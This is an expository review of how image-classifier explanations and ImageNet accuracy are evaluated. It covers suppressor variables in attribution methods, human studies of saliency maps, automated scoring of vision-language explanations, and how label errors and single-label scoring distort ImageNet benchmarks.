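where n is random noise from a standard normal distribution. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of an object that is lighter in one class than in the other, and x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it. The lighting n affects both.

The rule x₁ − x₂ equals z, so its sign always gives the correct class. The sign of x₁ alone is correct 84% of the time, because the noise is sometimes large enough to flip it. The wall, x₂, predicts the class no better than a guess on its own. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the class but helps the model remove noise from x₁.

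Different measures of importance disagree about x₂:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the rule | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy lost when its mean replaces it | 50 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy above chance on its own | 34 points | 0 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Replacing x₂ with its mean, zero, reduces the rule to x₁ alone and lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, so the wall counts as important in a removal test. The weights can exaggerate its importance further. If x₂ recorded only half the noise, the perfect rule would be x₁ − 2x₂, which gives the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one.

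*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works through a more general version of this problem. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, the usual forms of SHAP and pixel flipping all gave the suppressor some importance. Pattern, a method that uses the covariance in the last row of the table, gave it none.

Faithfulness metrics can penalise Pattern for this. If there is a third input, x₃, that the model ignores, Pattern gives x₂ and x₃ the same score of zero, so their order is arbitrary. In an insertion test that tracks accuracy, restoring x₁ brings accuracy to 84%. Restoring x₂ next brings it to 100%, but restoring x₃ next leaves it at 84%. A map therefore scores higher if it ranks x₂, the wall, above x₃.

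### Explaining the model or the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) regard marking x₂ as an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses nearly the same example to motivate a correction. Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Without this property, they argue, a radiologist may reject a good model because a map marks tissue unrelated to cancer, and a scientist may waste years on an irrelevant gene. Since removal tests also credit suppressors, they conclude that faithfulness metrics have the same fault and cannot detect it.

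They also question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. Let z = 1 and n = 0.5, so the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5 and the output is 1. If the lighting changes to n = 2, the inputs become 3 and 2, and the output is still 1. But if someone edits only the wall, the inputs become 1.5 and 2, and the output falls to −0.5. The edit changes the output by creating a combination of inputs that the lighting could never produce.

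The obvious reply is that the rule contains x₂, so an explanation that omits it cannot predict that the model will fail when somebody paints the wall. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends both kinds of explanation in a dispute over two versions of SHAP. One version varies features independently and gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores. The other respects the correlations in the data, so it can credit body mass index in a model that never receives it, because body mass index is correlated with features the model does receive.

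They argue that the choice depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model. A biologist wants to know which genes affect a drug response, regardless of which ones a particular model uses. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, the version that accounts for correlations found more of the 40. The other version did better on loans, but the test almost guaranteed this. It set the top-ranked features to their averages and measured the change in a linear model's output, which is what that version calculates for each feature.

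The version of SHAP that respects correlations still fails Haufe and colleagues' condition. In the lighting example, it gives the wall's brightness, x₂, a score of ½(z − tanh x₁). When z = 1 and n = −1.5, x₁ is −0.5, which points to the wrong class. The wall then gets 0.73 and the object only 0.27, because knowing the wall's brightness corrects the mistake.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can mislead, using the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, so a large breakfast makes a high reading weaker evidence of diabetes. Standard Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, therefore make carbohydrates look like evidence against diabetes, although one breakfast has no connection with the disease in this example. Their corrected version gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a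 diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the pixels of an ordinary photograph.

They also show that checking each feature separately is not enough. Suppose two features are independently +1 or −1, and the target is their product. (The paper prints the values as 0 and 1, but the example fails with those values.) Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A rule that allows marking only features individually associated with the target would exclude both.

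The two sides therefore define a correct explanation differently, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already compared the two definitions. If importance means influence on the model's decision, a correct map must match how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Checking this requires access to the model and a decision about which changes count, including whether the wall may change without the object. If importance instead means a relation to the target, the map must match the process that produced the data. Checking this requires knowledge of the data, and may also require knowledge of causes when features work together or share causes.

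Neither definition is enough on its own to find a shortcut. In the husky example, the animals' faces are associated with the labels, so a map that marks them satisfies the statistical association property even though the classifier used only the snow. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling the property necessary but not sufficient. Influence is also not enough, as their example of a hiring model shows. If the model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be exploiting the attribute or removing its effect from other inputs. An auditor needs to know both that the model responds to the attribute and what role the attribute plays in the data.

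A planted benchmark also depends on the definition of a correct attribution. Hesse and colleagues remove a beak and measure the model's output, so their expected answer describes the model. Zhou and colleagues expect all of the attribution to fall inside the altered region, because nothing outside it is related to the label. But if the alteration is a change of brightness, a model may compare the region with its surroundings to allow for the lighting, as x₁ − x₂ does, and a map that correctly showed this comparison would lose points. Assigning labels by coin toss guarantees that an accurate model uses the altered region, but the model may also use the rest of the image.

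## Human judgement of explanations

Deletion, the pointing game, weight randomisation and planted features all score an attribution map without having anyone use it. Studies with human participants test its use, but they measure four different things.

| What the study measures | A typical question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these maps do you prefer? | Whether the map is faithful |
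| Trust | Does this map make you trust the classifier? | Whether the classifier deserves it |
| Prediction | What will the classifier answer for this new photograph? | Whether knowing that helps with a real task |
| Decision | Is the classifier's answer right? | Whether the answer alone would have helped as much |

More trust is not always the aim. In the husky study, the explanations succeeded by lowering students' trust in a bad classifier.

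### The Grad-CAM studies

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, they took photographs containing exactly two kinds of labelled object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backprop. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the better result is modest. Deconvolution, an older method, scored 53.33%, although the researchers found its maps less pleasing than Guided Backprop's.

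The second study measured trust. It used two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and only photographs that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, on a scale where 2 meant "clearly more" and 0 meant "equally". VGG-16 averaged 1.00 with Guided Backprop and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their maps help people trust the network that generalises better.

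Picking the better of two networks is stronger evidence than a general feeling of trust. But the workers saw only correct answers, so the study could not show whether the maps would have helped them notice a wrong one. The Guided Backprop result is also odd, because those maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, yet the workers still favoured VGG-16 after seeing them. AlexNet's first layer uses much larger filters than VGG-16's, which may make its maps look rougher, and the workers may simply have preferred the tidier maps. Comparing two networks with the same design, one of them badly trained, would have been a better test.

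Researchers still use trust ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated 60 pairs of images and saliency maps on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating is desirable only if the classification was correct.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reasoned that people who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph. Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated this twice with further photographs. The researchers left maps out of the test because a method that simply encoded the classifier's answer in its maps would otherwise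 get a perfect score without teaching participants anything.

The utility score is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, participants who trained with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% and those who trained without maps averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34. Another group saw a control map that marked visually striking areas and used no information about the classifier.

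The study had 1,150 participants and included two other tasks. One used a classifier for leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The other used an ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
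| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and had the lowest score for the foxes, although no differences for the foxes were statistically significant. Plain gradients were among the least useful maps for the huskies but among the most useful for the leaves. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no maps for both the huskies and the leaves. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control maps lowered accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since the control maps did slightly better than no maps on the leaves.

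They then compared utility with deletion scores and found no useful relation. If anything, the methods with the best deletion scores helped people least. I would not read much into this negative relation, because the comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, and deletion rankings shift with the replacement value. The result also does not show that deletion fails to measure faithfulness. As Colin and colleagues point out, a list of all the classifier's weights would be entirely faithful but far too complex for anyone to use. But researchers cannot cite a good deletion score as evidence that a map is useful.

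They attribute the fox result to maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that marks an animal's ear does not reveal whether the classifier responded to a pointed tip or a broad base. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the regions they marked looked similar in both classes. This is a correlation, but their explanation fits the fox result better than unfaithful maps would, because the deletion scores for the foxes were not unusually bad.

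The choice of test photographs matters as much as the choice of maps, because people who misunderstand the snow detector can still predict its answers perfectly when the wolves, and no other animals, stand in snow. Colin and colleagues avoided this by choosing photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In ordinary use, an accurate classifier makes few mistakes, so people can predict its answers well by naming the animal, without learning anything about how it works.

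### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people decide if a prediction is right. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, mostly using photographs of birds. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also said which species they thought the classifier had chosen.

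The other two models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classify a photograph by comparing its regions with patches stored from training photographs. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

| Result on birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
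| Chose the right species, classifier correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the right species, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Identified the classifier's choice, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

Grad-CAM was the best of the four at helping people choose among species when the classifier was correct, and the worst at exposing a wrong prediction. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps identified its choice about twice as often as chance (25%), but identified the right species hardly more often than chance.

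Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They show clearly that people believed most of these predictions, but they did not test whether the explanations caused this, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, because the species names were hidden. That is true, but the group would have shown how often people accept predictions without relevant information.

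The participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was at least 6.2% higher for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for a high-risk one such as driving. In the agreement task, automatic localisation scores (the pointing game, its energy-based version and IoU) had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in a prediction.

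### Who takes part, and in what

Applying these results to real use assumes that the participants, task and images are similar there. Most sessions in Colin and colleagues' study lasted five to eight minutes, and those in *HIVE* averaged between seven and 14 minutes. Kim and colleagues concede that their set-up is far from real use, and would have preferred to study bird experts choosing a tool for their own work.

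*HIVE* also had to simplify some explanations. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity values these models use and grouped the stored patches by class, which is not how many of the models reach an answer. Colin and colleagues object that complexity burdens users, so removing it before the test makes complicated methods look better than they are.

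Experience with AI can also affect how people respond to explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied cases where an AI suggestion contradicted a person's first choice. With a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to the suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanation barely helped them tell good advice from bad. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Experience did not help with bar charts, and the experienced group switched to wrong suggestions more often (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%).

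Studies that count confidence as a benefit also assume that more confident users are more accurate, which recent evidence contradicts. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw the answer and did not improve with the explanation, although their confidence had risen. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many would have done better by accepting its answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It recommends making users do something active, such as saying why the AI might be wrong.

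### The case against human judges

Schuster and Boge call for "a step back from human evaluations" and a move towards consistency tests. Participants cannot see what the model used, so their answers do not make up for the missing ground truth. The *HIVE* results lend this argument some support, since people who believe most of a model's wrong predictions are poor judges of the explanations for them.

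For Colin and colleagues, an explanation should let someone learn a rule and apply it to new cases. An explanation that nobody can use has failed, however faithful it is. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a method whose explanations closely match the classifier but are still hard to use. The method summarises a classifier as a scorecard, in which parts such as a beagle's ears and paws earn points towards a required total. The cards match the classifier on about 99% of test images, with yes and no answers weighted equally. Thirty people studied three cards, each with six solved examples, and predicted the classifier's answers for 24 new photographs. They were right on only 60.4%, whereas applying the cards perfectly would have given 87.5%. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

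For three of the photographs, the card indicated yes but the classifier's output was no. Participants answered yes 70% of the time on these, which *AtomEx* interprets as following the card. But they answered yes to 64.9% of all the photographs, so they may have been inclined to say yes regardless of the card. The study also compares participants with guessing rather than with people who had no card, so it cannot show how much the cards helped.

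The two positions overlap. Schuster and Boge accept that an explanation must be simple enough to grasp, and that a researcher fixing a model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to accept one prediction. Their objection is strongest against ratings of how convincing a map looks, which measure plausibility. It is weaker against prediction tests, because these check participants' answers against the classifier's output. A map that leads people to infer a false rule will score badly in such a test if the false rule and the true one predict different outputs for the photographs used. A faithful map that people cannot read will also score badly, so researchers still need a separate test of faithfulness to find out why a map failed.

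### Explanations in words, scored by another model

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can explain their answers in sentences. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people who have to judge such an answer without seeing the image, as a blind user would. In one example, a model wrongly says that a photograph was taken at noon, and supports this with a clock and the shadows. The researchers propose two scores that could warn the user:

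- For Visual Fidelity, a language model turns the explanation's claims into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
- For Contrastiveness, the software hides any mention of the possible answers, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each of them. The score is the support for the chosen answer divided by the total support for all the answers.

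Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. On one dataset, excluding "unsure" responses, also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. Random scores did not help as much, so the gain did not come only from seeing a number. Labelling the score "AI confidence" instead made little difference. He and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a hint about correctness helps people decide whether an answer is right, but not that it helps them understand the model.

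Neither score measures faithfulness, in the sense of whether an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer. Visual Fidelity compares the explanation with the image, and the model in these experiments mostly wrote its explanation after giving its answer. Vision-language models can even write detailed reasoning about images they have not been shown.

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) present a tool for inspecting these scores and the evidence behind them. Before building it, they interviewed nine researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said they almost always use automated judges for open-ended text because human labelling takes too long. The tool adds a third score, Concept Attribution. To compute it, a model lists the visible details that matter to the question and checks what share of them the explanation mentions. The language model GPT-5.4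 does most of the judging.

One of their examples concerns a cow and a sheep. The recorded answer is that the animals compete, but the model being tested called their relationship symbiotic. Its explanation got a perfect 1.0 for Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals. Visual Fidelity was only 0.333, partly because a photograph cannot settle claims about how animals relate to each other. The text supported "symbiotic" with a strength of 0.915 and "competitive" with 0.995, so Contrastiveness was

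0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479.

In another example, the model called a black shirt white, and its explanation scored 0.001 for Contrastiveness. Hiding the colour words had removed most of the evidence that could separate the answers, so a good explanation of a shirt's colour could also score low, even though the low score looks right here. In the opposite error, an explanation for a wrong answer about the concentration of two solutions scored a perfect 1.0 for Contrastiveness and 0.75 for Visual Fidelity.

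Anyone who relies on these scores assumes that the judge interprets the image correctly, identifies which details matter and detects when an image cannot settle a claim. They also assume that the judge does not share the mistakes of the model it is judging. He et al. replaced their judge for Visual Fidelity with two smaller models and got comparable results. This is evidence of reliability, but the judges could still share errors.

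Hossain and colleagues tested their tool on 16 people with machine learning experience, who had ten minutes to look for faulty explanations or doubtful scores. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with the tool and 1.69 with a spreadsheet-style display. Nobody independently checked whether the flagged examples were real errors, so some of the gain could be false alarms. Trust in the automatic scores did not change significantly. Participants said they understood the scores better with the tool, but such self-ratings can be too generous, and people in *HIVE* lowered theirs after seeing how they had done.

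## ImageNet accuracy: one correct label per image

Unlike explanations, ImageNet classifications can be scored against recorded labels. Top-1 accuracy counts every mismatch with those labels as the model's mistake, but whether the model is actually wrong depends on how the labels were produced.

### How a photograph got its label

ImageNet's creators chose the labels first and then looked for photographs to fit them. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and queried several search engines with the synonyms for each class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that this method fixed a photograph's label before anyone checked the photograph.

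Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the candidate photographs for one class at a time. They saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and confirmed which photographs contained the object. Several people voted on each photograph, and the creators kept it if it won what *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calls a "convincing majority". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the workers saw no alternative labels, not even those of similar classes.

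The challenge version of ImageNet has over a million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Most researchers report accuracy on the validation photographs, so later teams relabelled those.

The workers answered whether a photograph contained a particular object, such as a hammer, whereas a classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels. A worker's "yes" determines the right choice only if the photograph has exactly one correct label and that label is the recorded one.

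*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) shows several ways the assumption of one correct label per image fails. One photograph labelled "hammer" also contains a screwdriver and a power drill. Another, labelled "quill", shows a feather boa, an error annotators can make more easily when "feather boa" isn't offered as an option. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a classifier gets no credit for picking the one that doesn't match the image's label.

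### Better than the answer key

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in 2020. They wanted raters to compare several labels at once without considering all 1,000, so they used six classifiers to propose candidates, about seven per photograph including the original label. When all six classifiers predicted the original label, the researchers kept it without having raters check it. Five raters judged each candidate for the remaining 24,889 photographs.

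The new labels, called ReaL (for Reassessed Labels), cover 46,837 photographs. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 because the rating left them with no accepted label. ReaL accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches any of a photograph's accepted labels.

By this measure, the original labels are 90.02% accurate. Two classifiers, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.55% and 90.54%, slightly higher than the labels normally used to grade them. BiT-L was used to help propose the new labels, which might have given it an advantage, but Noisy Student was not.

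Gains on the original labels had also become less meaningful. One extra point of ImageNet accuracy corresponded to 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

Models can learn which of several correct answers ImageNet is likely to have recorded. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Top-1 accuracy can therefore count a correct answer as wrong, and a model can raise its score by guessing the search query originally used to find the photograph.

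Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases. But random choice is a rather low standard. A model that always named the most prominent object would beat it wherever the recorded label tended to be that object. Prominence is unlikely to explain everything, because *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that the label often differs from what people consider the main object.

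### What the replication measured

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set with 10,000 new photographs, known as ImageNetV2. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and they suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder than the old ones. To investigate, they used each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. They drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect images from each by hand.

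| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Researchers usually mean the first set when they refer to ImageNetV2. All three sets are defensible tests of the same 1,000 classes, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. That is roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and its closest equivalents.

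Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a fault in the matching. A selection frequency based on about ten votes depends partly on chance. If a pool contains many poor examples, some of them will get high frequencies by chance, and a team that selects on those frequencies will choose worse photographs than it intended. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this kind of bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

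Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to the scoring rule in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's photographs have several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original set. A model therefore has more chances to give a valid answer that is marked wrong, so its top-1 accuracy could fall even if it recognised objects equally well in both sets.

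They scored 315 models in three ways:

- Under top-1 accuracy, models did 6 to 14 points worse on ImageNetV2.
- Under ReaL accuracy, which accepts any valid label, the gap was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models had a gap of less than one point.
- Under their own measure, the gap was 0 to 6 points. If a photograph has three valid labels, this measure checks the model's top three answers. It then averages the results so that photographs with one label, two labels and so on each count equally as a group.

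Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely due to single-label scoring. But the 16% comes from ReaL, and the 48% comes from a separate relabelling by some of the same researchers. Anzaku and colleagues also cite a study in which one team examined 1,000 photographs from each set and found several valid labels in 30.0% of the original photographs and 34.4% of the new ones. That difference of about four points could explain much less of the drop than the 32-point difference between 16% and 48%.

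The narrower gaps are also hard to interpret. If the labels for ImageNetV2 are more generous, models will score better there under ReaL accuracy whether or not they recognise more. The problem with the third measure is its weighting. Single-label photographs make up 84% of the relabelled original set, but together they count no more than the 0.3% with five labels. Even among photographs with the same number of labels, the models usually did worse on ImageNetV2 by this measure, and Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains.

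The strongest evidence that the gap is partly real is a comparison between people and models. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label photographs from both sets, allowing several labels per photograph, and then tested them on the full 1,000-class task. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. If faulty labels or the single-label rule fully explained the gap, the models should also have been equally accurate on both sets.

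The 11% to 14% drop is therefore a poor measure of how badly models generalise, because the choice of photographs and the scoring rule both contribute to it. Some of the drop still seems to come from a weakness of the models, but how much is not settled. Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points, and the third measure shows a gap of up to 6 points, but these figures come from different corrections.

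### Relabelling from scratch

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set again, using seven annotators they trained themselves. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups so that an annotator could focus on a few related classes at a time.

Before labelling a group, the annotators looked through its photographs and wrote down what each class contained. The class names did not always describe the photographs accurately. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but most of the photographs show maize. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

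The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. Two models suggested boxes and classes, which the annotators could ignore. The team also gave the same photographs to several annotators without telling them, compared the results and revised the guidelines when it found a new kind of problem. A second round of checks is still under way.

The result is called ReImageNet. Its counts show how often the premise behind top-1 accuracy holds:

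| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, the recorded one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One ImageNet class, but a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the recorded one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, but not the recorded one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Only the photographs in the first row fully satisfy the premise. The recorded label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which together make up about 12% of the photographs. Those in the third and fourth rows, 33.3% of the total, have several labels. No classifier can give a correct answer for the photographs in the last row, although one that reproduces the wrong label still gets credit. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), about 5% of photographs had no correct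 ImageNet label.

### Why annotators could not label everything

Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object that belonged to an ImageNet class. This rule seems objective and seems to avoid the problem of choosing one label, but the annotators kept finding objects only a few dozen pixels wide. A photograph of a balloon also contained a distant minivan and its wheels, and one of a fountain contained people in T-shirts and socks.

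An annotator had to zoom in to see such objects, and could often recognise them only from their surroundings. For example, a few pixels were probably a sock because they were at the end of a leg. The list of labels therefore depended on how long each annotator kept looking. Two careful annotators could follow the same rule and produce different lists, and neither could be sure that theirs was complete.

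The team changed the rule to cover objects that stand out when a person first views the photograph. This is more practical, but people differ in what they notice, and Volkov and colleagues concede that some variation between annotators remains. (All seven also have a European background, which may affect how they interpret some classes.)

The share of photographs with several labels therefore depends partly on the labelling instructions. Earlier relabellings found shares between 11.0% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive rule they started with. This is another reason to distrust the comparison of 48% with 16%.

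### Which models gain from better labels

Volkov and colleagues scored models against the old and new labels, leaving out the photographs with no ImageNet class. The supervised models in the table learned from ImageNet's training labels, while the multimodal language models learned from much broader collections of images and text.

| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
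| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

The supervised models are still well ahead, but the old labels exaggerated their lead. EVA-02's advantage over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

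On single-class photographs whose original label was correct, EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave the corrected label 46.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for EVA-02. This is probably because supervised models learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its classes, since the training labels came from much the same process as the test labels.

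The annotators' tools may also have favoured some models. In the second round of checks, annotators see suggestions from multimodal language models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions can influence people. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs, annotators fully or partly accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it disagreed with them. Many of these changes were probably real corrections, but when an annotator has changed a label at a model's suggestion, matching that label is weaker evidence that similar models are accurate.

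The new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones either, because a model now gets credit for predicting any of a photograph's labels. To restore a test with one correct label per image, the team cut the photographs into 38,628 crops, each containing one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 77.8% on the crops, while SigLIP2-g, a model trained to match images with text, scored highest at 78.9%. This restriction can change which model ranks first, but it also changes the task, since cropping removes context that a model may legitimately use.

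### Test sets made of failures

When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models get wrong. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified in ten different crops, and ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops.

Repeated failure on an image is assumed to mean that the image is hard, for example because it has an unusual viewpoint or a half-hidden object. But a model that correctly identifies a feather boa will also fail every time if the recorded label is "quill".

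In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often this happens by applying such filters to ImageNet's validation set, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison, each trained on ImageNet labels, misclassified the same 1,892 photographs. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those 1,833 had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs with a decision.

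The increase follows from how often each kind of photograph survives the filter. If π is the share of wrong labels at the start, c is the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survive and f is the share of all photographs that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πc / f.

Guo's counts give approximately these numbers:

| | Wrong label | Right label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
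| Before the filter | 5,410 | 43,502 | 48,912 |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 1,118 | 715 | 1,833 |
| Share that survives | 20.7% | 1.6% | 3.75% |

So θ = 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or about 61%. Correctly labelled photographs start out eight times as numerous, but a wrongly labelled one is roughly 13 times as likely to pass the filter, so most of the photographs that remain are wrongly labelled.

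Most wrongly labelled photographs are filtered out because at least one of the 66 classifiers predicts the same wrong label. These matches may sometimes be coincidences or confusions between similar objects, but they also fit the evidence that models learn ImageNet's labelling patterns.

Another 26% of the remaining images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11% are suitable for a hard test set, because they show a single, correctly labelled object that no model named correctly.

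Stricter filters leave a larger share of wrong labels among the photographs they keep. When Guo kept only the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, about a quarter of the set remained, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Across different filters, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of photographs kept halved. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for more of their apparent errors, with 18% for AlexNet and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

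ImageNetV2 also contains wrong labels. All 66 classifiers misclassified the same 726 photographs, and people who separately relabelled those photographs found that 67% had wrong labels. This weakens the case for treating the hardest part of ImageNetV2 as a test of generalisation.

### Evidence that the damage is limited

ImageNet-A shows that a test set built from models' failures need not be full of label errors. No one has relabelled the whole set, so Guo had one person label 200 of its photographs without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 photographs this person could decide on, 10% had wrong labels, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

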